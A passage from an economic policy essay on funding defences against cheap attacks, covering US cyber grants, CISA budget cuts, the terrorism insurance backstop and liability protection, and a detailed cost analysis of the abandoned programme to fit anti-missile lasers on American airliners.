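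These targets also need help that AI companies aren't well placed to give. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University point out in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but somebody still has to install the patches without breaking anything. That is hard in a water plant, which runs continuously on fragile systems with too few staff.

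### What governments pay for

Public money has four main uses here, and the sums differ enormously.

| Use | Programme or proposal | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making shared defenses | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €20 million since 2022 | Operating |
| Making shared defenses | Matching credit for finding and fixing flaws with AI | $500 million, once | Proposed in April 2026 |
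| Helping poor targets | US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 billion over its first four years | Awaiting renewal |
| Helping poor targets | AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million over five years | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Pursuing attackers | Cyber Crime Center, part of US immigration enforcement | $5 million | In a House spending bill for 2027 |
| Insuring extreme losses | US terrorism insurance backstop | A share of up to $100 billion in yearly losses | Runs to the end of 2027 |

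The Sovereign Tech Agency, which paid for the 2024 audit of PHP, spends German public money on free software used worldwide. By 2025 it had supported about 60 projects. German taxpayers therefore pay part of a cost that American and Japanese site owners avoid. The clinics had the same problem, but here it arises between countries.

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro want Congress to provide a $500 million credit to help pay for using advanced AI models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. They justify the sum by noting that cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. The credit is over three times as much as Anthropic has promised defenders. Kertai and Castro don't specify who would have to match the money, or at what rate. A dollar-for-dollar match would exclude the poorest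 operators unless someone else paid their half.

The AI Cyber Defense Act is a smaller version of the same idea. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced it after a series of attacks on water facilities. It would give operators of critical infrastructure free use of AI models and technical help, with priority for public, nonprofit, rural and small operators (Starks 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). If all the money the bill authorizes went to the 50,000 water systems, each would get $400 a year, and Congress would have to appropriate that money separately. A pilot that the White House's cyber office announced in Texas has no significant budget and relies on companies to volunteer their services.

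The state and local grants are the largest existing programme for poor targets. Congress created them in 2021, and states must pass at least 80% of the money on to local services. State and local associations have asked for $300 million a year to continue them, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school and water districts, so the local share would come to less than $2,700 each, which wouldn't pay for the $20,000 of monitoring. The money goes further when a state buys one service for many towns, as many states have planned to do. States also had to add their own money, and the required share for most rose from 10% in the first year to 40% in the fourth.

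The association of state technology chiefs has made restoring these grants its top request to Congress (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November (StateTech, 2026, *States to Congress*). They may succeed next year. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, plans to extend the programme and give more help to water systems (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

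Public money for pursuing attackers is justified because an arrest protects every future victim, and no single clinic would pay for it. The $5 million in the table is a small part of what the government spends on this, since the FBI and the military also go after hackers. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would let contractors run offensive cyber operations with their own equipment. In the clinic example, though, such efforts reduce spending on protection only if they cut attacks to fewer than one campaign every two years.

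### The cuts at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns Americans about new attacks and helps operators of critical infrastructure resist them. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, about a third, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025, according to Greig (2026), *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The acting director planned to hire 300 people.

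| Fiscal year | What the administration requested | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A cut of $495 million | The House passed nearly $2.6 billion, almost $300 million below 2025 |
| 2027 | A cut of $707 million | A House committee approved a bill with $2.4 billion; temporary funding lasts until December 11, 2026 |

The 2026 figures come from MeriTalk and SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*, and the 2027 figures from Signal Media's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* and CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the administration's 2027 request could lead to another 900 layoffs. Congress has reduced the cuts but not prevented them. At $2.4 billion, CISA would have about 15% less than in 2025.

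House Republicans describe what they are cutting as redundant or duplicative. Their bill sets aside $31 million for critical new hires and moves $100 million from earlier budgets to CISA's core work, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026). Some of the cuts may have removed waste, since nobody has published a good measure of their effects. In October, CISA began a yearlong review of its services, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. But the agency made its cuts before starting this review, and it did both in the same two years in which AI made attacks cheaper.

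### The terrorism insurance backstop

Before September 2001, standard American business insurance covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). After the attacks, insurers largely stopped offering it. Congress responded in 2002 with a backstop, a promise that the government would pay part of the losses insurers could not carry.

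Insurers must offer terrorism coverage to their business customers. The government contributes only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million, a threshold called the trigger. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year on the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

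Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in those premiums and faces $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. After all but the largest attacks, the Treasury must then collect 140% of what it paid, or $560 million here, through surcharges on business insurance. The backstop is in effect a loan from taxpayers to everyone who buys business insurance, and taxpayers lose money only when an attack is enormous.

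The federal government has never had to pay out under its terrorism insurance backstop. An insurance lobbyist quoted in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) praised the programme for costing taxpayers virtually nothing. That is true so far, but the government charges no premium for taking on a risk that a private company would want to be paid for.

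The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the backstop can cover cyber insurance, but most cheap attacks wouldn't qualify. An attack must be violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, and the attackers must intend to coerce the American public or influence the government. A gang that wants ransom money probably doesn't meet that test. A campaign that broke into 100 of the hypothetical protected clinics would also fall below the trigger, because it would cost $100 million. Snape (2026) writes in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that exclusions in the underlying policies can also leave customers exposed.

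Clinton wants a similar backstop for cyberattacks that hit many companies at once. It would be most useful if one flaw in a popular AI model or cloud service caused losses everywhere on the same day, because insurers can't spread that kind of risk among their customers. The backstop would have to drop the test of the attackers' motives, so the government would be insuring ordinary crime. Requiring total losses to pass a high threshold could keep it from paying for everyday break-ins.

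Congress seems unlikely to make that change soon. The House passed a renewal by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate followed on September 28 without a recorded objection. Both bills would extend the programme to 2034, but they differ on important thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so the chambers still had to agree on one text. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but called cyber risk unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

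The backstop collects nothing before an attack, so it has no fund for Congress to spend on something else. But it also has no money for prevention.

### The passenger security fee

Congress also created a fee in 2001 to help pay for airport security. At first, passengers paid $2.50 per flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Since July 2014 they have paid $5.60 for each one-way trip, and later that year Congress limited the fee to $11.20 for a round trip. Airlines add the fee to the ticket price and send it to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and baggage.

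The fee has never covered the full cost. It brings in more than $4 billion a year, while the TSA spends around $11 billion, so general taxes pay for most of the rest. Airlines used to pay a separate security fee, but Congress abolished it in the same 2013 budget deal that raised the passengers' fee.

That deal also diverted part of the passengers' money to reducing the federal deficit. Congress set a fixed amount for each year, which doesn't shrink when fewer people fly, and later extended the schedule to 2027. The amount for 2026 is $1.64 billion, or about $2 of each $5.60 fee. That leaves the fee covering only about a quarter of the TSA's costs, instead of nearly 40%. The scheduled diversions from 2014 to 2027 total $19.1 billion.

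One can defend the diversion as mostly bookkeeping. General taxes pay for more than half of the TSA's budget, so fees that go to the Treasury could be seen as repaying some of that money. Total security spending is what matters to passengers, and earmarking the fee doesn't settle that total, because Congress can spend every dollar of the fee on the TSA and reduce what it adds from taxes. The House's 2027 bill would cut the TSA's funding by nearly $350 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026).

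A levy on AI developers would face the same risk, since any Congress can undo an earlier one's promise. A law could send the money straight to a separate fund, without a yearly vote, so that Congress would at least have to divert it openly. The money may be even safer if an organized group depends on it. Insurers, builders and lenders all want the terrorism backstop, and they began lobbying for renewal long before it was due to expire. Airline passengers, by contrast, hardly notice a few dollars in the price of a ticket. If a levy paid for monitoring that thousands of towns used every day, the towns would probably object to losing it.

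### Paying for the careless and the profitable

Taxpayers can object that they neither wrote the insecure software nor profited from the AI. Public money may help owners who neglected their systems for years, and it may go to many who would have protected themselves without it.

In the clinic example, the cost of a grant program depends heavily on which clinics are eligible. A clinic with only $200,000 in assets gains $8,000 a year from protection that costs $20,000, so its owners would buy it only with a grant of more than $12,000. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 clinics are in this position. A grant of $12,500 to every clinic would cost $125 million but change the behavior of only those 1,000. Limiting the grant to them would cost $12.5 million and have the same benefit. The government would have to check the clinics' finances, and some owners would hide assets to qualify, but it could pay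 for the checks out of the $112.5 million saved.

Careless owners are a smaller problem when public money pays for precautions instead of losses. Punishing them would also hurt people who had no say in the owners' decisions. Patients can't choose their hospital's patching policy, and most households can't change their water supplier.

The $500 million credit would buy the use of AI models, so some of the developers that made attacks cheaper would also earn money from the defense. If computing costs a developer 40 cents per dollar of list price, the hypothetical figure used earlier, spending the credit at list prices would give developers $300 million more than their computing costs. The government could insist on paying only those costs, which would buy two and a half times as much use. It could also require developers to provide the match. Or it could pay now and recover the money through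 a levy on developers, so that maintainers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to decide what developers owe.

### Budgets that follow the last attack

Public budgets often rise after an attack and fall when people stop worrying. Within weeks of attacks on water systems in nine states in 2026, federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding to protect infrastructure, according to Teale's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026). Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026) repeated a report that Republicans in Congress, who had earlier voted to cut CISA's funding and staff, were moving to restore both after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked a company.

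This pattern wastes money, since CISA has to recruit and train replacements for the people it let go. It also favors whichever target was recently in the news. Water systems now have several proposals, but the next attack might hit school payrolls.

Murphy and Stone found that companies behave in much the same way, so leaving the cost with targets wouldn't avoid the problem. But companies don't all cut their budgets in the same year, whereas one vote in Congress can weaken help for every town. A programme with automatic funding would be steadier. The AI Cyber Defense Act names a sum for five years, but Congress would still have to approve the money in later votes.

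### Liability protection instead of money

A government can also encourage precautions by limiting lawsuits, which costs it almost nothing. The SAFETY Act of 2002 did this for products and services that protect against terrorism. Companies feared that lawsuits over one failed bomb detector could bankrupt them, so some might not have sold any. Under the Act, a company can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for approval of its product. If a terrorist attack then leads to lawsuits over that product, the company owes no punitive damages, and its total liability is limited to the amount of insurance the department required it to carry. A higher level of approval also gives the company a defense that can defeat many claims.

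Clinton would offer similar protection to AI developers, and to companies that use AI, if they follow recognized security standards. This would be a strong incentive, but victims would pay for it. Suppose the department requires $100 million of insurance and an attack causes $400 million of harm for which a court would otherwise have held the company responsible. The victims would get at most $100 million between them and bear the rest themselves. A grant of the same value would appear in the federal budget, where voters could see it.

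The Act can also reach further than its supporters might expect. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked courts to rule that the Act shielded it from victims' claims because its security contractor had the department's approval. The parties settled for $800 million before a court decided the question.

Supporters can reply that victims also gain if the protection brings a useful product to market that prevents attacks. That is a good argument for protecting a small company with a new detector, but a much weaker one for protecting AI developers, which already sell their models to millions of people without it. Zelikow and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, in which public testing institutes publish guidance that would help to define a safe harbor for reasonable behavior. This would still let victims sue careless developers.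 A government that wants to offer developers more protection could pay victims' uncovered losses itself, which would shift the cost to taxpayers.

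## The American programme to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles

People should check that a defense is worth buying before they argue over who should pay for it. After terrorists fired two cheap missiles at an airliner in Kenya in 2002, members of Congress proposed an anti-missile system for every American passenger jet. Six years of development and testing cost $270 million, according to Magnuson's *Shot down*, but the government equipped no airliners. Judging by the published estimates, that was probably the right decision for the fleet as a whole, but the case for protecting a few hundred aircraft that might fly into war zones was much stronger.

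### The weapon and the Mombasa attack

A man-portable air defense system, or MANPADS, is a military anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2006), it is five or six feet long, weighs 35 to 40 pounds and can reach an aircraft about four miles away. Black-market prices ran from a few hundred dollars for an old model to almost $250,000 for a new one. Most types steer themselves toward the heat of an engine. Airliners cruise too high for the missiles to reach, but every flight climbs and descends through their range.

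Manufacturers in about 20 countries had made more than a million shoulder-fired missiles. The number in terrorists' hands was highly uncertain, with estimates ranging from 5,000 to 150,000.

On November 28, 2002, attackers linked to al-Qaeda fired two missiles of an early Soviet type at an Israeli charter jet leaving Mombasa, Kenya. Both missed. *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, described this as the first such attack on a commercial aircraft outside a combat zone. A year later, a missile hit the wing of a DHL cargo plane leaving Baghdad. The crew lost their flight controls but returned to the airport by varying engine power.

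The Congressional Research Service found only six suspected missile attacks on large civilian jets between 1978 and early 2006. Two killed everyone on board, three damaged the aircraft without killing anyone, and in the sixth, at Mombasa, the missiles missed. The other five took place in conflict zones. Wider counts list about 36 attacks and 24 aircraft lost, but they include helicopters and small propeller planes, some of which may have been carrying soldiers.

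### What the government tested

In 2003, at the direction of Congress, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a programme to find out whether military anti-missile systems could work on airliners. In January 2004 it chose three teams and paid each $2 million for a preliminary design. The arms makers BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman proposed lasers, while a team led by United Airlines proposed decoys that burn cooler than ordinary flares. A United spokesman told Aviation Today that the airline wanted to be involved from the start if the equipment would become mandatory.

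DHS dropped the decoys that August and gave BAE and Northrop Grumman about $45 million each to build prototypes, according to DHS's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Programs Countering Missile Threats to Commercial Aircraft*. A third phase, from 2006 to 2009, put the systems on aircraft in service. FedEx flew Northrop Grumman's version on cargo planes, and American Airlines was to fly BAE's on passenger routes between New York and California.

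The two systems worked similarly. Sensors on the aircraft scanned for the ultraviolet light of a missile's motor. A small turret then turned toward the missile and shone a laser into its heat sensor, so that the missile lost track of the engines. Jensen (2010) reported in *Missile defense* that this took two or three seconds and that the crew learned of it only afterwards, because a violent maneuver might interfere with the laser.

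Military aircraft already carried anti-missile lasers, but the equipment needed repair after roughly 300 hours of use. An air force can manage that because it flies from a limited number of bases with its own mechanics. American airlines used more than 400 airports, and DHS estimated that supporting unmodified military systems there would cost up to $10 billion a year. DHS therefore asked the makers for at least 3,000 hours between failures and a price of no more than $1 million for the thousandth unit.

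DHS also limited the running cost, though published accounts of the limit differ. In 2004 FlightGlobal reported a limit of $500 per take-off and landing, and GAO later reported $350 per flight. *Life Cycle Cost Normalization for Comparability* (Hoy and Willstatter, 2007) lists a ceiling of $300 and a more ambitious goal of $150. It also counts about 970 wide-body aircraft making two flights a day each and 3,480 narrow-body aircraft making five, on roughly 350 days a year. At $300 a flight, running the systems on all of these aircraft would cost about $2 billion a year, so in a little over two years the airlines or the government would have spent as much on running them as on buying them.

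In autumn 2007, testers at the White Sands range fired 29 missiles at laser systems on a gondola that gave off the same heat as a Boeing 747. Rediess (2008), who managed the programme, reported in *Counter-MANPADS Programs* that the trial met its objectives. Rediess said that both systems could protect airliners, with some limitations, but still broke down far too often to be cost-effective.

Neither system reached 3,000 hours between failures in the DHS trials. BAE said its equipment had logged 1,200 hours without maintenance. Northrop Grumman cited 14,000 maintenance-free hours on Marine Corps helicopters, but that total covers several machines, so it doesn't show how long a single unit lasts. Both companies, which had a commercial interest in the programme, told Jensen that they could beat the cost targets.

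The Obama administration requested no more money for the tests in its 2010 budget, and the equipment was removed from the airlines' aircraft. Congress never ordered airlines to carry it. Magnuson quoted a congressional staffer who complained that DHS had started with the military's solution and hadn't looked at a range of options. Jim Tuttle, who headed the DHS division in charge, replied that Congress had asked for something available soon and that only the lasers qualified.

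### How many attacks would justify the cost

The best-known study of the costs, by the American research organization RAND (2005), estimated that putting laser jammers on all 6,800 American airliners would cost $11 billion, and operating them would cost $2.1 billion a year. It put the total, including development, at $40 billion, or $25 billion if the equipment met DHS's reliability goals. For comparison, the federal government was spending $4.4 billion a year on security for all forms of transportation.

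RAND's press release gives the $40 billion as a cost over 20 years, but *The Economic Implications of Terrorist Attack on Commercial Aviation in the USA* (Balvanyos and Lave, 2005) cites it as a ten-year figure. Ten years fits better, because 20 years of operation at $2.1 billion a year would cost $42 billion, excluding the purchase of the jammers. Over ten years, the total comes to about $4 billion a year.

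RAND put the direct loss from a downed airliner at about $1 billion. Balvanyos and Lave break this down into $200 million to $250 million for a large aircraft and $2 million to $2.5 million in settlements for each of 300 passengers. *Missile Defensive Systems and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (Downing, 2009) cites RAND estimates that a week's shutdown of air travel would cost more than $15 billion if it led to lasting losses, and a month's shutdown more than $70 billion.

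Suppose the jammers defeat 80% of the attacks that would otherwise bring down an aircraft. DHS asked for success rates of 80% to 90%, depending on the type of attack. If each downed aircraft costs the country $15 billion, the jammers save an average of $12 billion per attack. They cost $4 billion a year, so they pay for themselves if there is one otherwise successful attack every three years. If only the direct loss counts, they save $0.8 billion per attack and break even at five such attacks a year.

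The break-even number of attacks per year is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss per attack and the share of attacks defeated. The table applies this formula to three cost estimates.

| Yearly cost of the jammers | Direct loss only, $1 billion | Week's shutdown, $15 billion | Month's shutdown, $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion (RAND) | 5 attacks a year | 1 every 3 years | 1 every 14 years |
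| $2.5 billion (RAND, if reliability goals were met) | 3 a year | 1 every 5 years | 1 every 22 years |
| $2.15 billion (DHS, around 2010) | Almost 3 a year | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 26 years |

The last row comes from a later official estimate of $43 billion over 20 years, which better reliability might have cut by $10 billion. The estimate covered only wide-body and larger narrow-body passenger aircraft, so it doesn't show that the jammers had become cheaper since RAND's study.

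Between 1978 and early 2006, missiles destroyed or wrecked four large civilian jets worldwide, about one every seven years, all in conflict zones. If each successful attack on an American airliner shut down air travel for a week, such attacks would have had to occur more than twice as often as that to justify the $4 billion a year that RAND estimated the defenses would cost.

History may be a poor guide to terrorism, since the attacks of September 2001 had no close precedent. Senator Charles Schumer, a sponsor of legislation on missile defenses, asked viewers of PBS NewsHour's *Defending the Sky* to imagine terrorists shooting down planes in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles at once, and people then not flying for months. If such an attack would cost $70 billion, the jammers are worth buying even at RAND's price when its chance is at least 7% a year but not when it is 1%, and nobody had good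 evidence for either probability.

Supporters could also object that a legal settlement understates what a life is worth. If each of the 300 passengers' lives were valued at $10 million, the direct loss would be about $3.2 billion, and the break-even point would fall from five attacks a year to three every two years, which is still a far higher rate than anyone had seen.

The lasers may defeat fewer than 80% of attacks. Missiles hit two American military transports near Baghdad in December 2003 and January 2004, although both aircraft carried defenses. But Northrop Grumman's Jack Pledger said the company's military system had saved a British transport three times. The lasers also do not work against rifles, rocket-propelled grenades or missiles that a person steers by laser beam. If they defeated 40% of attacks instead of 80%, the number of attacks required in every cell of the table would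 double.

Charles Peña of the Cato Institute, a Washington research institute, argued that the government could surely find $11 billion, less than 0.5% of the federal budget. Gerold (2005) quotes his argument at length in *The Complexities of Civil CounterMANPADS*. But that figure excludes running costs, and almost any programme looks small compared with the federal budget. RAND concluded that the money could buy more safety elsewhere for the time being, and that better and cheaper jammers might be worth buying later.

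### The cost of the public's reaction

Most of the loss in these estimates would fall on people who were not on the attacked aircraft. Balvanyos and Lave, in a draft study funded by DHS, estimated the cost of grounding all flights for two and a half days, the length they assume for the September 2001 shutdown. Airlines and their suppliers would lose $1.6 billion in spending, and people who couldn't travel would lose $4.75 billion. Adding $1 billion for the aircraft and its passengers brings the total to $7.35 billion, 86% of it from the grounding.

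The travelers' loss is the least certain part of the estimate. It measures consumer surplus, the difference between what a flight is worth to a passenger and its price. Balvanyos and Lave started with an average fare of 11 cents a mile and assumed that nobody would pay more than $2.20, the standard fare per mile between Pittsburgh and Washington. If demand falls in a straight line between those prices, the yearly surplus is half the $2.09 difference times 660 billion passenger-miles, or about $1.9 billion a day. They believe the true figure is higher because some people would pay more than $2.20. It could also be lower for a short closure, since a person who flies three days late still gets most of the benefit of the trip.

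Officials control much of this cost because they decide whether to close airports after an attack and when to reopen them. Balvanyos and Lave want them to settle in advance how many airports to close and for how long, and to prepare the public for a possible attack. Such planning costs very little and could prevent much of the loss that the jammers were meant to prevent. If it cut the total loss from $15 billion to $3 billion, spending $4 billion a year on jammers would be justified only if there were five attacks every three years that would otherwise succeed.

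A missile that misses could also frighten people as much as one that hits. Then the jammer would save the aircraft, but the country would still suffer the shutdown, and the break-even point would return to five attacks a year. A successful defense might instead reassure passengers that flying was safe. Balvanyos and Lave say that neither they nor anyone else can predict the reaction. I think this is a more serious problem for the jammers than their breakdowns, because engineers can improve reliability but nobody can test the public's response before an attack.

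### Who would have paid

The Congressional Research Service (2004) described two bills that would have required missile defenses on every jet in scheduled passenger service. Downing recounts that the Commercial Airline Missile Defense Act, which called for defenses on all American airliners, died in committee. Another bill passed the House by 423 votes to 0, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill dealt with securing foreign missiles, certifying defensive equipment as safe to fly and checking airports for weak points, but left open who would buy the jammers.

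In 2004, FlightGlobal reported that people in the industry expected the government to buy and install the equipment and the airlines to run it. On RAND's figures, the government would have paid $11 billion once and the airlines $2.1 billion every year, so the airlines' total would have exceeded the government's in the sixth year. This split gives airlines a good reason to demand equipment that rarely breaks down and adds little to fuel use, but it also lets a government order a defense without counting the cost of running it.

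According to Gerold, the Air Transport Association, which lobbied for the airlines, said that defending aviation should be "fully supported by general tax dollars" and complained that the equipment makers were behind much of the push for deployment. Several of the association's members were close to bankruptcy. One of its executives, John Meenan, told PBS NewsHour that the programme would cost $100 billion to $150 billion over its life.

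Northrop Grumman officials gave a very different figure: $1 per passenger to buy, install, operate and eventually dispose of the equipment, according to Satellite Today's *Northrop Ends Test Of Missile-Thwarting System On Civilian Planes* (2008). They put the total for the fleet at no more than $4 billion. American airlines carried roughly 700 million passengers a year at the time, so $1 from each of them over the equipment's 20-year life would come to $14 billion. The $4 billion can therefore cover little more than the purchase.

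| Source of the estimate | Total | Cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | $14 billion over 20 years, at $1 per passenger | $1 |
| DHS, around 2010 | $43 billion over 20 years | About $3 |
| RAND | $40 billion over 10 years | About $6 |
| Air Transport Association | $100 billion to $150 billion | $7 to $11, if spread over 20 years |

The company that wanted to sell the jammers gave the lowest estimate, and the group whose members might have had to pay for them gave the highest. RAND had less at stake than either. DHS's later figure covered fewer aircraft and was closer to RAND's than to the others.

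Passengers could have afforded any of these amounts, and Congress could have collected the money through the passenger security fee it had created in 2001. If every airline had to pay, each could also have raised its fares without losing customers to a rival, though some people would have driven instead. The Air Transport Association said that neither airlines nor their customers could bear the cost. That seems exaggerated for customers, but a passenger could reasonably ask why $6 should go to jammers when it might prevent more deaths elsewhere.

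GAO reports that in 2008 the pilots' union agreed with the airlines that they couldn't afford the jammers. Instead, the union proposed a computer system that lets a crew steer and land by engine power alone, as the DHL crew had managed by hand. NASA had demonstrated the technology on several types of aircraft, and the union expected it to cost a fraction of the jammers' price. It could also help after an ordinary mechanical failure.

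### Aircraft that the military charters

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, American airlines promise to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency and in return get a share of its routine transport business. As of June 2008, they had committed 1,240 aircraft. Downing, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, thought whoever sends an aircraft into danger should pay to protect it. Airlines that fly to risky places for their own profit would buy their own defenses, and the Defense Department would at least share the cost when it sends the aircraft.

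By that principle, putting jammers on every airliner at public expense would be wrong. Downing also considered equipping about 1,100 reserve aircraft, for which the Defense Department would probably pay $1 billion to $2 billion. But some of those aircraft fly only within the United States, and the owners of others had joined the reserve mainly for the contracts. Under a narrower plan, the Department would pay to equip 300 long-range, wide-body aircraft, roughly the number it expected to need in a major war. Airlines that wanted to offer more would equip them at their own expense and recover the cost through their contract prices. Many would have had a reason to do so, because the contracts were worth more than $2 billion a year.

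The narrower plan does much better in the break-even calculation. Northrop Grumman had estimated a price of $1.9 million per aircraft for a fleet of 300, and Downing puts the running cost at about $300,000 per aircraft a year. The ten-year total is $1.47 billion, or $147 million a year. With the same 80% effectiveness, the jammers would pay for themselves if an attack that would otherwise succeed occurred about once every five years. This counts only the direct loss of $1 billion per attack, so it doesn't depend on any guess about public panic.

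Attackers hit the DHL plane and the two military transports near Baghdad within three months, so one attack every five years was plausible during the Iraq war. That rate wasn't certain, because all three aircraft landed and the military sent most of its chartered flights through Kuwait. Spare parts for a small fleet might also have cost more than Downing's figure. Even so, far fewer attacks would have justified protecting the chartered aircraft than protecting the whole fleet.

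As DHS's tests ended, an executive at Northrop Grumman, one of the equipment makers, suggested that the Defense Department might pay to protect some 800 aircraft it leased. Burt Keirstead of BAE, another maker, proposed installing only the wiring in advance on aircraft that fly overseas, and adding the jammers if a threat appeared at a destination. This would avoid most of the expense in years without a threat, but it would help only if somebody noticed the threat before the first missile was fired. Representative Steve Israel introduced a bill in 2007 for a pilot programme on reserve aircraft. It never got out of committee, and he tried again in 2009.

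### Why Israel chose differently

The Israeli government paid to protect the country's airliners. FlightGlobal reported in early 2004 that the government had chosen decoys, the cheaper approach, which DHS rejected later that year. DHS said the Israeli airline El Al could use equipment that American airlines couldn't because its aircraft flew out of one airport, so it could keep all its maintenance staff there.

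Israel also had far fewer aircraft to protect. RAND's $4 billion a year is about $590,000 for each American airliner. At that rate, protecting a fleet of 40 would cost $24 million a year. The protection would pay for itself if the fleet faced one attack every 34 years that would otherwise have succeeded, even counting only the direct loss. A small buyer would probably pay more per aircraft, so the break-even rate of attack would be higher. But terrorists had just fired at an Israeli airliner, and they were more likely to target another one than any particular American plane.

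The attackers in Mombasa chose their target because it was Israeli, and a safer or better-run Israeli airline would have been in the same danger. That is a good reason for a state to pay, and American airlines made the same argument about attacks on the United States. But a defense worth buying for 40 likely targets may not be worth buying for 6,800 unlikely ones, so Israel and the United States could agree on who should pay and still make different decisions.

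### Buying back missiles and guarding airports

The US government also tried to keep the missiles away from terrorists. A State Department programme paid to destroy surplus weapons in poorly guarded foreign depots and to improve security at others. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reported in *Congress Appropriates $40 Million for DHS Counter-MANPADS Program* that the State Department programme had eliminated more than 20,000 missiles and was due to receive only about $8 million that year. By RAND's estimate, the jammers would have cost more than that a day. By 2010 the number of missiles destroyed had passed 30,000.

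Tuttle told a conference that the government also bought missiles on the black market, according to Gerold. American officials worked with other countries to tighten export controls, so that fewer new missiles would reach people who might resell them.

Destroying a missile protects every aircraft it could have threatened, while a jammer protects only the plane that carries it. The State Department's programme would cost $80 million over ten years at $8 million a year. If it prevented a single $1 billion loss in that time, it would repay its cost more than twelve times over. It's impossible to know whether it did, because most of the destroyed missiles would probably never have reached a terrorist. Hundreds of thousands remained in the world's arsenals, and an attacker needs only one or two. Buying missiles on the black market may also encourage thieves to steal more, because it gives them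 a reliable customer.

Guarding the areas around airports was less promising. Downing calculated that police would have to watch an area six miles wide and 50 miles long for every runway. For New York City's five major airports, that meant more than 1,000 square miles with 10 million people. FAS obtained a DHS report showing that officials had assessed the danger at all 443 commercial airports by December 2005 and had collected about 400 plans for reducing it. The report had little information about what the airports had changed. DHS had also decided against neighborhood watch programmes, partly because it didn't consider the missiles a high-risk threat to aircraft inside the United States. It was nonetheless spending tens of millions of dollars on defenses against them.

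The arms maker Raytheon offered an airport-based system that would detect a nearby missile and disrupt its guidance with microwaves. A developer told PBS NewsHour that it would cost about $25 million per airfield, and that protecting the 25 to 30 largest airports would cover 70% of American take-offs and landings. At that price, 30 airports would cost about $750 million. Satellite Today later reported Raytheon's price as $2 billion for 25 airports, still far below the $11 billion for jammers on every aircraft.

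Raytheon's rivals pointed out that an aircraft would lose this protection when it flew abroad, where most of the known attacks had taken place. Pledger also said that a missile could reach an airliner as far as 75 miles from an airport. Tuttle thought that defending airport perimeters would cost ten times as much as the jammers and take five times as long, which seems inconsistent with Raytheon's figures. An independent test of the system's cost would have been more useful than either estimate.

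### How far the comparison with AI goes

Terrorists could buy an old missile for less than the price of a used car, while protecting every American airliner would have cost billions of dollars a year. The clinics' defenses also cost far more than the attacks, but they prevented losses worth twice what the clinics spent, whereas the jammers might have prevented none. Knowing that a defense costs far more than an attack is therefore not enough to decide whether it is worth buying. That depends much more on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

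Attacks on computers are far more frequent than missile attacks on airliners. Large jets faced six suspected missile attacks in 28 years, while GreyNoise's decoy servers drew over 200,000 attempts to exploit the PHP flaws within about a week of the patch. With so many attempts, a security company can measure which defenses work and a clinic can form some idea of its risk, whereas DHS had to rely on tests and simulations.

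Most of the attempts on PHP failed, however, so a large number of attacks doesn't by itself justify a large expense. Some of the AI-enabled attacks that governments fear most would also be rare, such as one that shut down many cities' water at once. For those, as with missiles, officials would have to compare a known yearly cost with a disaster whose probability nobody knows and whose cost would depend largely on how the public reacted.

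Software is also cheaper to protect than aircraft. Every aircraft needed its own jammer or a share of one, and jammers cost up to $1 million each, but anyone can copy a software patch for free. Even with the labor of installing it, the clinics' shared repair cost far less than protecting each clinic separately. A water plant that can't easily stop its pumps to test an update is more like an airline, which loses money whenever an aircraft is out of service.

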